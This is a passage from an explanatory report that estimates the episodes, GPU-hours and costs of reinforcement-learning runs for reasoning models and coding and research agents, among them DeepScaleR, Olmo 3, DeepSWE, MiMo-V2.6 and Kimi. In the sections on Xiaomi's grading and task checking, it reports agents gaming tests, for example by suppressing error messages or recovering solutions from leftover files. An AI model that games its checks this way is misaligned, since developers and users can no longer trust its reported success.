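The last stage gained as much as the middle one with fewer than half as many episodes, though some of that gain may have come from letting the model finish longer solutions. The first stage's gain is also hard to interpret because Agentica's results table lists the starting model at 28.8%, not 22.9%. The lower score may come from a test under the 8,000-token cap. If so, part of the first stage taught the model to fit its answers within the cap. Measured from 28.8%, the complete run gained 14.3 points.

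Luo and colleagues estimated that repeating DeepSeek's experiment with a model this small would take at least 70,000 A100-hours, with a cap of 32,000 tokens or more and about 8,000 updates. Their own run took about one-eighteenth of that. The saving splits into two factors:

- number of updates: 8,000 against about 1,700, or 4.7 times fewer
- GPU-hours per update: 8.75 against 2.2, or 3.9 times fewer

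Luo and colleagues attribute the saving to both the distilled starting model and the staged cap. The first factor is probably due in large part to the starting model, which could already reason at length. Staging mainly affects the second factor, so staging alone may account for a saving closer to fourfold than eighteenfold. This estimate is uncertain because nobody carried out the 70,000-hour run. At the batch size of DeepScaleR's later stages, 8,000 updates would take 16 million episodes, three times as many as R1-Zero used.

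Training on a much smaller budget can also improve this starting model. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* describes training it on four A40 GPUs within 24 hours, or at most 96 GPU-hours. Accuracy on AMC 2023, an easier competition, rose from 63% to 80%, and the score on the 2024 AIME reached 46.7%, above DeepScaleR's 43.1%. A score of 46.7% is 14 of the 30 AIME problems, so it may come from one attempt at each, which would give it a standard error of about 9 points. Agentica averaged DeepScaleR's score over 16 attempts per problem. The result is therefore weak evidence that a run with one-fortieth of DeepScaleR's GPU-hours outperformed it.

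### One problem and two million episodes

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model answered each copy eight times, with a cap of 3,072 tokens per answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on 1,209 problems gave. Its average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with one problem and to 35.9% with 1,209.

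The training used very few prompts but about 2 million episodes (2,000 steps of 1,024 episodes each), roughly as many as DeepScaleR used with 40,000 problems. If a data point in Cotra's formula is one episode, this experiment doesn't reduce the amount of data. It shows that a model can learn a great deal from repeated attempts at the same task.

Many of those episodes came after the model had mastered the problem. Its accuracy on the training problem levelled off before step 100, but its average benchmark score rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Group sampling gives no learning signal when every attempt succeeds, but Wang and colleagues had added an entropy term to the training objective, which favours more varied output. In a test with another problem, improvement largely stopped after about 150 steps without that term. More varied attempts presumably include some failures,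 so the model can again learn by comparing them with the successes.

To choose the problem, Wang and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems, then ranked the problems by how much the model's success rate on each had varied. At the same batch size, this took another 512,000 episodes. But careful selection wasn't essential, since training on just one problem raised the MATH500 score by at least 28 points for 12 of the 14 they tried. One of these runs reached its best score, 64.0%, after only 20 steps, or about 20,000 episodes.

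The starting model mattered more than the choice of problem. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on one problem raised its six-benchmark average from 17.5% to 19.0%, and training it on 1,209 problems raised the average to 19.8%. The distilled model used for DeepScaleR gained 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one.

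### Olmo 3, including the experiments

The Allen Institute for AI has given an unusually complete account of development costs. Its Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which follows instructions without long reasoning, and a Think version, which reasons at length. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours of the final runs:

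| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base, including supervised training on reasoning | 246,513 | 1,120,912 |
| Think: preference training and reinforcement learning | 10,046 | 96,561 |
| Instruct: supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning | 4,169 | 7,128 |

Reinforcement learning improved instruction following by 8 to 13 points and complex reasoning by 5 to 6 points over the preference training stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

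The final stages of the larger Think model took 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as those of the Instruct model. During reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the Think model processed 18.7 billion tokens, 33 times as many as for Instruct. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to both longer responses and more training steps. For the smaller models, the Think stages took only 2.4 times as many GPU-hours as the Instruct stages, so training a model to reason at length doesn't multiply compute by a fixed factor.

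Responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, with a cap of 32,768, so 18.7 billion tokens correspond to at most about 1.9 million episodes. Dividing 96,561 GPU-hours by that number gives 186 GPU-seconds per episode, or 10 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. The hours include some preference training, which inflates this estimate, but there were probably fewer than 1.9 million episodes, which would raise the true figure.

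R1-Zero took a similar amount of GPU time, about 101,000 hours, and generated at least 26 billion tokens. Its episodes were about half as long as Olmo 3's, and there were nearly three times as many. Olmo 3 had already learned to reason from supervised examples, whereas R1-Zero learned this through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that doubling the length of episodes reduces the number needed.

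Those supervised examples had a cost of their own. The institute spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer generating data for several stages and removing problems that the model already solved too easily. (These hours are on AMD processors, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.)

Experiments during development added even more, taking 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours spent on training, or 82%. For reinforcement learning, the share was 91% to 93%, so all the runs together took 11 to 14 times as much compute as the final ones. Comparing only final runs leaves out this development compute. If longer episodes make training less stable, much of the additional compute could go to failed attempts that developers seldom report.

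The published totals may also leave out part of the reinforcement-learning training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the last reinforcement-learning runs for the original Think model took about five days, with at least one day lost to instability. The institute then continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension comes to 112,896 GPU-hours, more than Morrison and colleagues count for all the Think stages, so their total probably excludes at least some of the extension.

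GPU memory can also limit episode length. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, trained a model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, on up to 512 H200 GPUs. They could initially train on sequences of up to 48,000 tokens, for which the stored outputs of the model's layers took about 18 gigabytes. Some of the harder tasks needed at least 64,000 tokens. Splitting each sequence between two GPUs allowed much longer sequences, but it halved the number that the system could process in parallel and reduced accuracy. Moving the stored outputs to the computers' ordinary memory raised the limit by 50%, to 72,000 tokens, and lowered hardware efficiency by only about 0.1%.

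INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8% on the 2024 AIME. Its developers started from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base model and gave it supervised training before reinforcement learning, so the final score doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

### Software agents

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a software-repair agent that the company trained with the group behind DeepScaleR. The agent searches and edits files and runs commands in its own copy of a code repository. It earns a reward of 1 if its changes pass a selection of tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The developers started from Qwen3-32B and used 4,500 tasks. Training took 200 updates, with 512 episodes in each, and lasted six days on 64 H100s. That gives:

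- episodes: 200 × 512 = 102,400
- GPU-hours: 64 × 144 = 9,216
- GPU time per episode: 324 seconds
- cost at $2 per GPU-hour: about $18,400, or 18 cents per episode

On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 23% to 42.2%. Together AI also advertises a score of 59%, but it gets this by generating 16 attempts and selecting the best one with a separate model and additional tests.

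The $18,400 doesn't include the processors that ran the repositories, or the failed experiments. In four of those experiments, the developers first trained the model to imitate solutions by Anthropic's Claude models, then applied reinforcement learning and saw no improvement after 100 updates. If these runs used the same batch size as the successful run, they took about 205,000 episodes in total, twice as many as the successful run. Two other collections of tasks gave limited gains, often because every attempt at a task failed.

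Training led the agent to take more turns per episode but write less in each one. It learned to use around 2,000 tokens on a difficult step, such as finding the cause of a bug, but only 100 to 200 on a routine search.

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on 128 H200s. They first ran it ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and trained it to imitate the 6,548 successful attempts, about 9% of the total. They then applied reinforcement learning in two stages, with ten attempts at each task. The table gives the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. The last two columns use recent tasks that weren't in the training set.

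| Stage | Cap | SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, May | New tasks, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Imitating its own successes | 65,000 tokens | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| First stage of reinforcement learning | 65,000 tokens, 40 turns | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second stage of reinforcement learning | 131,000 tokens, 80 turns | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

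After Golubev and colleagues doubled both caps, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the new tasks were within the margin of error. The gain can't be credited to longer training episodes alone, because the second stage also used harder problems and a larger batch, and the final model was tested with twice as much context.

The higher turn cap also changed the reward. Golubev and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew from 0 at 10 turns to 1 at the cap. An agent that solved a task in 25 turns lost 0.5 under the 40-turn cap but 0.21 under the 80-turn cap. Episodes became longer in the second stage, as one would expect from a smaller penalty on long solutions.

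Golubev and colleagues used about as many episodes as DeepSWE. One pass through their listed tasks would take about 93,000 episodes, while the more than 100 iterations they report imply at least 100,000. Neither count includes the 72,490 attempts made to collect successful examples for imitation.

The two projects disagreed about what to do with episodes that reach the cap. DeepSWE's developers left them out of the update, along with episodes that ran out of time. They found that this prevented or delayed a collapse in training, partly because an agent that stumbled on a correct fix and kept going no longer earned a reward for it. Golubev and colleagues warn that the agent often repeats itself in long episodes. If training ignores these episodes, the agent doesn't learn to stop and may get stuck more often.

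For reasoning models, leaving such episodes out seems to have worked well. DeepCoder-14B, a programming model from the DeepScaleR group, trained with caps of 16,000 and then 32,000 tokens. *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* credits this rule for the model's ability to use longer contexts. According to Together AI, raising the test-time limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens increased the model's score from 57.8% to 60.6%.

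### Reasoning and agent runs compared

The next table lists these runs, pricing H100s at $2 an hour, as *Olmo 3* does. Where the running time is unknown, the table gives the number of GPUs.

| Run and starting model | Length cap | Prompts | Updates | Compute | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, distilled Qwen 1.5B | 8,000, then 16,000 and 24,000 tokens | 40,000 | about 1,700 | 3,800 A100-hours, $4,500 | AIME 2024: 28.8% to 43.1% |
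| One-example training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,072 tokens | 1 | up to 2,000 steps | 8 A100s | MATH500: 36.0% to 73.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 32,768 tokens | – | – | 96,561 H100-hours, $193,000 | Complex reasoning: up 5 to 6 points |
| INTELLECT-3, GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 48,000 to 72,000 tokens | – | – | up to 512 H200s | AIME 2024: 90.8% at the end |
| DeepSWE, Qwen3-32B | 64,000 tokens and 100 turns in tests | 4,500 | 200 | 9,216 H100-hours, $18,400 | SWE-bench Verified: 23.0% to 42.2% |
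| Golubev and colleagues' agent, Qwen2.5-72B | 65,000 tokens and 40 turns, then 131,000 and 80 | 7,249, then 2,028 | more than 100 iterations | 128 H200s | SWE-bench Verified: 11.4% to 39.0% |

The closest comparison between reasoning and agent training is between Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model, and DeepSWE, an agent. Both have about 32 billion parameters and were trained on H100s. A DeepSWE episode took 324 seconds of GPU time, about 1.7 times the roughly 186 seconds for an Olmo 3 Think episode. But the whole DeepSWE run took less than a tenth as many GPU-hours, because it used about one-eighteenth as many episodes.

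The Qwen3-8B run on long documents, described earlier, used the same number of episodes as DeepSWE. DeepSWE took 11.5 times as many GPU-hours with a model four times as large. If GPU time grows in proportion to model size, the remaining factor of about three would come from longer episodes, waiting for tools and any differences in hardware efficiency.

In these examples, agents trained on far fewer episodes than most reasoning models trained on mathematics. We would expect the opposite if longer episodes needed to be more numerous. However, the counts show only how many episodes each project used, and a project with 9,000 GPU-hours can't run 2 million episodes of five GPU-minutes each. DeepSWE might have kept improving with ten times as many episodes. It also started from a model that could already reason and solved nearly a quarter of the test tasks, so Together AI's description of the agent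 as trained "from scratch" is misleading about how much training such an agent needs.

Similar starting models can gain very different amounts from reinforcement learning. Golubev and colleagues list SkyRL-Agent-14B, an open agent based on Qwen3-14B, which improved from 18.0% to 21.6% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, which started from a larger Qwen3 model, gained more than five times as many points.

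### Gains without a correct reward

A large gain from a small budget may have little to do with learning to solve problems. Wang and colleagues tested this with a problem about the wind pressure on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, although their training set lists it as 12.8. The untrained model already carried out most of the solution correctly and gave 12.7 in 57.8% of its attempts. They then changed the answer that earned a reward:

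| What earned a reward | MATH500 score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, the listed answer | 74.8% |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| 929,725, an absurd answer | 64.4% |
| Nothing, with only the entropy term | 63.4% |

The entropy term alone raised the score by 27.4 points, about 70% of the gain with the listed answer. Rewarding the answer 929,725 gave nearly the same result because the model almost never produces it, so all attempts in a group fail and only the entropy term affects the update. Rewarding the answer 4 was worse than giving no reward, so rewards did influence what the model learned.

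Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, whether the model trains on one problem or many, to the model learning to present its answers properly. In one example, the untrained model kept repeating the same word and never gave a final answer. A model can correct this kind of fault quickly. If most of a 38-point gain comes from better formatting, the number of episodes behind it is a poor measure of the data needed to learn mathematics. Counting episodes only after the formatting problem has gone, when about 11 points of improvement remain, would be more informative.

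The starting model for Golubev and colleagues' agent had a similar problem, often writing commands that the software couldn't read. Training it to imitate successful attempts fixed much of this and added about 9 points before reinforcement learning began. The 18.5 points gained during reinforcement learning are therefore better evidence of what it can do, although better formatting may account for some of them too.

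Benchmark problems may also have been in a model's training data. Luo and colleagues checked for overlap between their training and test problems, and DeepSWE's developers excluded repositories that appear in SWE-bench Verified, but neither check covers the text used to pretrain the Qwen models. The new tasks in Golubev and colleagues' study are a stronger test, and most of the improvement carried over to them. The agent gained 20.5 points on the tasks from May and 17.1 on those from June, compared with 27.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

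Some of that improvement was greater reliability on tasks the model could already sometimes solve. Before training, it solved 40.0% of the May tasks and 36.6% of the June tasks at least once in ten attempts, more than the trained agent solved on the first attempt. With ten attempts, the trained agent solved 52.5% and 53.7%, so it could also complete some tasks that the starting model had failed in all ten attempts. Before the second stage, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, so their budget doesn't include the training needed to learn those.

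## Developers' reports on training agents

The open agent projects used about 100,000 episodes each and could afford few more. Larger companies have since trained agents on more and longer episodes. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reports its costs in unusual detail in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Episodes for the two models averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens, more than twenty times the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

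### What an agent episode contains

In *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, describes an agent for web research. At each turn, the agent thinks and then searches, opens a web page or runs code. The episode ends when the agent decides it has finished, and the reward depends on the outcome.

The trainer uses tool results as context but adjusts only the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote. Data that Xiaomi prepared for training a smaller model gives a rough idea of their share. MiMo generated 77.4 billion tokens of data on coding, security, visual and general tasks, and the smaller model learned to predict only 27.2 billion of them, or 35%. The share was 26% for general tasks, 31% for coding, and 44% for security and visual tasks. If the remaining tokens are mostly text that MiMo read, and its own training episodes had a similar balance,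 an average episode contained about 40,000 to 50,000 written tokens. But the balance varies greatly between models. In the SWE-bench measurement by Zhu and colleagues, only about 3% of the tokens were written by the model.

The computation needed to read a token also differs between models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a design that runs most of a long input through only half of the model's layers, which roughly halves the computation needed to read it. For such a model, counting all tokens equally would overstate the compute used by an agent that mostly reads.

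Episode length varies widely within a single training run. Across 25 of Xiaomi's data sources, the highest average number of generated tokens was 90 times the lowest, and the longest average duration was 66 times the shortest. A source whose episodes take 66 times as long needs about 66 times as many running at once to supply the same number per update. Short episodes also finish first, so the first batch after a restart contains too few long ones. Xiaomi makes up for the missing episodes with completed ones saved from slow sources.

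Moonshot AI discounted rewards to encourage its agent to finish research in fewer steps. If the agent succeeds after T steps, step i earns r × γ^(T − i), where r is the final reward and γ is below 1. With an illustrative γ of 0.95, the first step earns 0.32r in a 23-step success and 0.08r in a 50-step one. Discounting reduces the noise from crediting early actions with a distant result, but it also weakens the signal for an early decision that determined the outcome, such as choosing the right line of research.

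### Lengths in training and in use

Moonshot AI's finished research agent takes an average of 23 steps per task. The company's *Kimi Deep Research Overview* gives the same figure for the product, along with averages of 74 search terms and 206 web addresses per task. Without context management, an agent could fill its context window within 10 turns. Moonshot AI therefore had the agent keep important information and discard documents it no longer needed, which extended single episodes to more than 50 turns. In an early comparison, a model trained with this method took 30% more turns and performed better.

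The next table separates training figures from figures for finished models. A context window is the most text a model can take in at once, so it limits the length of a single context but is a poor guide to the length of the average episode.

| Model | Length in training | Length in use or tests | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Researcher | up to more than 50 turns | 23 turns on average | – | – |
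| Kimi K2 Thinking | – | hundreds of steps | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | window of 256,000 tokens | 32 billion | about 15 trillion more |
| Kimi K3 | window of 1 million tokens | – | 104 billion | – |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | average of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, window of 1 million | – | 15 billion | 48 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | average of 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, window of 1 million | – | 42 billion | 30 trillion |

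The figures for K2 come from *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for K2.5 and for K2 Thinking's steps come from *Kimi K2.5* (2026). According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 is the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The numbers for its active parameters and training window come from codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on the model's technical report.

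A model's context window can be much longer than its average episode. MiMo-V2.6's typical episode used only 11% to 15% of its million-token window. A model may also be less reliable in the later part of its window. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a million-token window whose ability to find details in a text is highly stable up to 128,000 tokens.

Newer models sometimes write less than their predecessors. Moonshot AI found that models trained under a strict token budget often failed to benefit from a larger one later, much as *Budget Internalization* reported. It therefore alternated between two training phases. In one, on problems the model already solved often enough, a correct answer earned a reward only if it stayed within a budget based on the length of earlier correct answers. In the other, the model could write up to the maximum length. Applying this method to K2 Thinking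 shortened its output by 25% to 30% on average with little effect on scores. K2.5 used about 25,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME, compared with 30,000 for K2 Thinking, and scored slightly higher.

### Xiaomi's training budget

Each of Xiaomi's updates used 25,088 episodes (16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts), totaling 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens. About 68% of the training data covered coding. The rest covered visual design (13%), general tool use (12%), cybersecurity (4%) and following information in long contexts (3%).

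Xiaomi's timeline of hardware and software failures covers 30 updates for each model. If the runs ended after those updates, each used about 750,000 episodes and between 81 and 111 billion tokens. On that assumption, an episode cost about $3.50 for Pro and $1.20 for Flash. The episode count excludes the uninformative groups that Xiaomi discarded, although generating them presumably added to the cost.

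Pro's training may have continued beyond 30 updates. Xiaomi attributes 43.8% of Pro's cost to generating episodes, 43.5% to learning from them and 12.7% to grading. At $2 per GPU-hour, the learning share would pay for about 565,000 GPU-hours. Processing the tokens from 30 updates in that time would use only about 1% to 2% of an H100's peak speed, which is normal for generation but surprisingly low for learning. GPUs that spent much of the time waiting, or a price above $2 an hour, could also explain the low use. Because there may have been more updates, the 750,000 episodes are a minimum and the costs per episode are maximums.

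If Pro and Flash were trained for the same number of updates, whatever that number was, Pro cost 2.9 times as much as Flash. It has 2.8 times as many active parameters, so with similar episodes and equal batches, cost rose nearly in proportion to active parameters.

During this training, Pro's score rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks that shares its name with Together AI's agent. Flash's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. Both models had already learned from agent episodes during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and had gone through a short round of supervised training. The $2.6 million and $0.9 million figures exclude those stages.

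### Paying for better rewards

Xiaomi's grading, which accounted for the 12.7%, produced more information than a pass or fail. For most coding tasks, a separate agent examined all 16 attempts at a task together and ranked the successful ones by code quality. The trainer then moved credit from lower-ranked successes to higher-ranked ones, keeping the total credit the same.

Suppose eight of 16 attempts pass, so each success has an advantage of 0.5. If four of these are good solutions with a quality factor of 1 and four are clumsy ones with a factor of 0.5, the advantages become 0.67 for the good solutions and 0.33 for the clumsy ones. They still add up to 4. (Xiaomi also limits the rescaling and recentres the result.)

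For some coding tasks that the model usually solved, Xiaomi prepared detailed grading criteria in advance. It multiplied the test result by two scores, one for the solution and one for the agent's behaviour. Attempts that all pass can then receive different rewards, so the group can still contribute to the update. The scores add some of the information that a pass-or-fail reward lacks about an episode of more than 100,000 tokens, but they depend on the grader's judgement.

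Grading also affected episode length. Xiaomi trained two copies of Flash on coding tasks alone, one with the comparative grader and one without. In the copy without the grader, the number of turns and tokens grew quickly, more episodes hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. That copy also increasingly used workarounds to pass the tests, such as suppressing error messages. The copy with the grader took about the same number of turns throughout training, its token use grew slowly, and its pass rate kept improving through update 52. Since both copies trained on the same tasks, the longer episodes without the grader resulted partly from poor rewards.

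### The share of pretraining compute

Pretraining took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for Flash, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Assuming 8 FLOP per active parameter per token for generation and learning combined, 30 updates of reinforcement learning took about 3 × 10²² FLOP for Pro and 10²² for Flash, or 0.4% and 0.3% of pretraining compute. Attention over long contexts raises these shares, but probably not above 1%.

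Reinforcement learning's share of the cost is much larger than its share of the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and cost about $6 million. At the same price per FLOP, pretraining would have cost about $15 million for Pro and $9 million for Flash, so reinforcement learning added about 17% for Pro and 10% for Flash. For DeepSeek-R1, it added about 5%. The MiMo estimates are rough because Xiaomi's actual pretraining costs could be quite different, but they show that the arithmetic alone is misleading, since a FLOP of reinforcement learning cost far more than a FLOP of pretraining. If the runs continued beyond 30 updates, reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic was higher and the difference in cost per FLOP was smaller.

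Reinforcement learning's share of compute also depends on how much pretraining a developer has done. Moonshot AI trained K2.5 on about as many additional tokens as it had used for K2, raising total pretraining compute from about 3 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same reinforcement-learning run would therefore be about half as large a share for K2.5 as for K2.

The best-known cost figure for a Kimi model is a training cost of $4.6 million, which *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* attributes to CNBC. The figure includes no separate amount for reinforcement learning. Pretraining K2 took about as much computation as pretraining DeepSeek-V3, so at DeepSeek's price, pretraining alone would have cost about $6 million. The $4.6 million must therefore exclude some costs or be based on cheaper computation.

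### Sub-agents and context resets

An episode used to be one continuous text, but many newer agents spread their work over several texts. When an agent's context fills up, the software may replace it with a summary so the agent can continue. The agent may also start sub-agents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of the task in a separate context.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes a hierarchy for recording agents' work. A sample is one prompt, and each of the 16 attempts at it is a sequence, which corresponds to an episode as defined here. A sequence can contain several contexts, each made up of segments, such as a message from the model or the result of a tool call. An agent that starts three sub-agents and summarises its own context once produces five contexts but receives only one final reward. Counting contexts would make this look like five shorter episodes, although training still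 has to assign credit for the reward across the actions in all five.

By default, Xiaomi applies the result of a sequence to every token that the model wrote in it. It makes exceptions for errors it can identify, such as malformed tool calls, which get no credit in a successful attempt and a larger penalty than the rest of the text in a failed one. These corrections divide credit more finely without requiring more episodes, but they don't identify which sub-agent made an important mistake in judgement.

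For K2.5, Moonshot AI used the reward to train only the orchestrator, the agent that divides up the task, and kept the sub-agents' parameters fixed. The trainer treats the sub-agents' reports as tool results and doesn't train on their individual actions. *Kimi K2.5* explains that training all the agents together could be unstable, and that a correct final answer doesn't mean every sub-agent did good work.

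Moonshot AI measures the length of these episodes in critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose an orchestrator takes ten steps and, in one of them, starts 20 sub-agents. They take 30 steps each on average, and the slowest takes 50. The episode then has three different lengths:

- 10 steps from which the model learns
- 60 critical steps, which determine how long the episode takes
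- 610 steps in total, which determine how much computation it uses

More compute per episode therefore does not necessarily make credit assignment harder. The trainer divides the reward among only ten steps, although it runs 610. Variation in the sub-agents' work still adds noise to the reward, so the episode may be harder to learn from than an ordinary one of ten steps. In Cotra's framework, the sub-agents increase the compute used for each data point but do not necessarily increase the number of data points in proportion. Moonshot AI reduced the compute per data point early in training by using smaller models as sub-agents.

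The orchestrator also had to learn when dividing a task was worthwhile. Moonshot AI at first added a reward for starting sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tended to do everything itself. This gave it an incentive to start sub-agents needlessly, so Moonshot AI added a second reward that depended on whether they finished their assigned work. It reduced both rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the task's result. In tests that required a wide search for information, the system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 79.0%, compared with the single agent's 72.8%.

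Context resets can also change scores without any change in training. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, K2.5 scored 60.6% with a single context, 74.9% when the software discarded earlier material as the context filled up, and 78.4% with sub-agents. Comparisons of models on long tasks therefore have to use the same rules for managing context.

### More episodes or fewer

The table compares Xiaomi's runs with DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Together AI's software-repair agent. Token counts for MiMo include text that the model read.

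| Run | Average tokens per episode | Episodes per update | Updates | Episodes | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 5,000 | 512 | 10,400 | 5.3 million | $0.04 |
| Together AI's DeepSWE | – | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | $0.18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 110,000 to 150,000 | 25,088 | at least 30 | at least 750,000 | at most $1.20 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 110,000 to 150,000 | 25,088 | at least 30 | at least 750,000 | at most $3.50 |

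Xiaomi's MiMo run made 30 updates and used about a seventh as many episodes as R1-Zero, but three to four times as many tokens. Much longer episodes therefore didn't require proportionally more episodes. However, MiMo started with agent skills from earlier training, while R1-Zero had to learn to reason at length during its run, so the comparison doesn't show that long tasks are easier to learn.

Agents trained on larger budgets used more episodes than the open projects. If 68% of MiMo's episodes were for coding, it used at least 510,000 coding episodes, five times as many as Together AI. The 4% for cybersecurity would be about 30,000 episodes. A general agent's total covers many skills, some of which may have needed very little data.

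Xiaomi's batch size, the number of episodes per update, was 49 times what DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Xiaomi gives mainly practical reasons for this. A large batch keeps thousands of GPUs busy, and because the software has to reprocess unfinished episodes after each update, fewer updates mean less repeated work. Xiaomi also changed its optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, because the previous one had become less efficient with large batches. Larger batches would also be expected if long episodes produce noisier gradients, but given Xiaomi's reasons, the batch size by itself is weak evidence about how much data long episodes require.

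Other developers have changed their training methods for longer tasks. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, trained GLM-4.5's agent skills with outcome rewards and repeated self-distillation, then moved to asynchronous training for GLM-5. Cursor, which makes a code editor, expects its agents to handle tasks that would take a person hours. It says in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) that this will require algorithms that make better use of delayed rewards, as well as infrastructure for long episodes.

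### The cost of building tasks

Agents need an environment to act in, such as a code repository or a simulated office with files, databases and software. They also need tasks whose results can be checked reliably. One environment can be used for many tasks, so environments and tasks have separate costs.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cost of automatically generating an environment at $4.10 and a task at $0.18. The highest environment cost was $11.80, for software engineering. At $4.10 per environment, the total cost per task is $4.28 with one task in each environment and about $0.22 with 100. The study ranks adding environments above the other ways of spending a larger budget, and estimates that this would remain true until an environment cost about $40.

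For small models, building environments can cost more than training. In the same study, 1,000 updates of a model with 4 billion parameters took about five H100-hours, or about $10 at $2 an hour, which is less than the price of three environments. In *EnvFactory* (2026), reinforcement learning for a model of the same size took about 20 GPU-hours, and generating 1,000 example episodes for the earlier supervised training took about another 20. Building one environment took about 223,000 tokens, about as many as two of MiMo's episodes. Most were input tokens, and 93% of attempts to build an environment succeeded.

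Environments cost less relative to training as models and training runs get larger. At $11.80 each, 4,500 new environments would have cost about $53,000, almost three times the GPU cost of training Together AI's agent. Xiaomi's 30 updates used 47,040 prompts. Even if each prompt had needed its own environment at that price, the total would have been about $555,000, or a fifth of the cost of Pro's reinforcement learning. Building the tasks would have cost more than training Pro only if each prompt had cost over $55, and Xiaomi could use the same tasks for Flash.

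Checking tasks can add substantially to these prices. Xiaomi had an agent attempt each coding task four times, and another agent compared the attempts with the test results to find tests that rejected correct solutions or accepted wrong ones. Four attempts would cost about $6 if each cost as much as generating an episode for Pro. Where a reference solution existed, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to check that the results were stable. A separate agent then looked for ways to cheat, such as recovering the solution from leftover files, and Xiaomi repaired the environments until that agent found no more. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of episodes during training.

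Some tasks are cheaper to create because the difficult part already exists. For cybersecurity tasks, Xiaomi used OSS-Fuzz, a collection of tens of thousands of confirmed software faults. The agent has to construct an input that triggers a particular fault, and a program checks whether the type and location of the crash match the original report. Other tasks came from public repositories, employees' requests and commercial suppliers. Licence fees and staff time could make Xiaomi's tasks cost much more than an estimate based on automatic generation.

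Generated tasks also have to be difficult enough for the model to learn from them. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek tested 50 of its generated agent tasks. Its own experimental model solved 12% at the first attempt, and the best of three closed models, GPT-5, solved 62%. If every task had a 12% pass rate, 87% of groups of 16 attempts would include at least one success, so most would contribute to an update. DeepSeek then trained a model only on generated tasks, with long reasoning before answers turned off, and its scores improved on three separate tests of tool use. Such transfer reduces the work of building tasks, because a developer doesn't need a separate environment for every situation in which the agent will work.

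## Closed laboratories: public statements and outside estimates

DeepSeek and Xiaomi published enough detail for readers to estimate how many episodes they used and what each one cost. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have published almost none of this detail. They mostly describe their reinforcement-learning compute in ratios, such as ten times as much as for the previous model.

### What the developers have said

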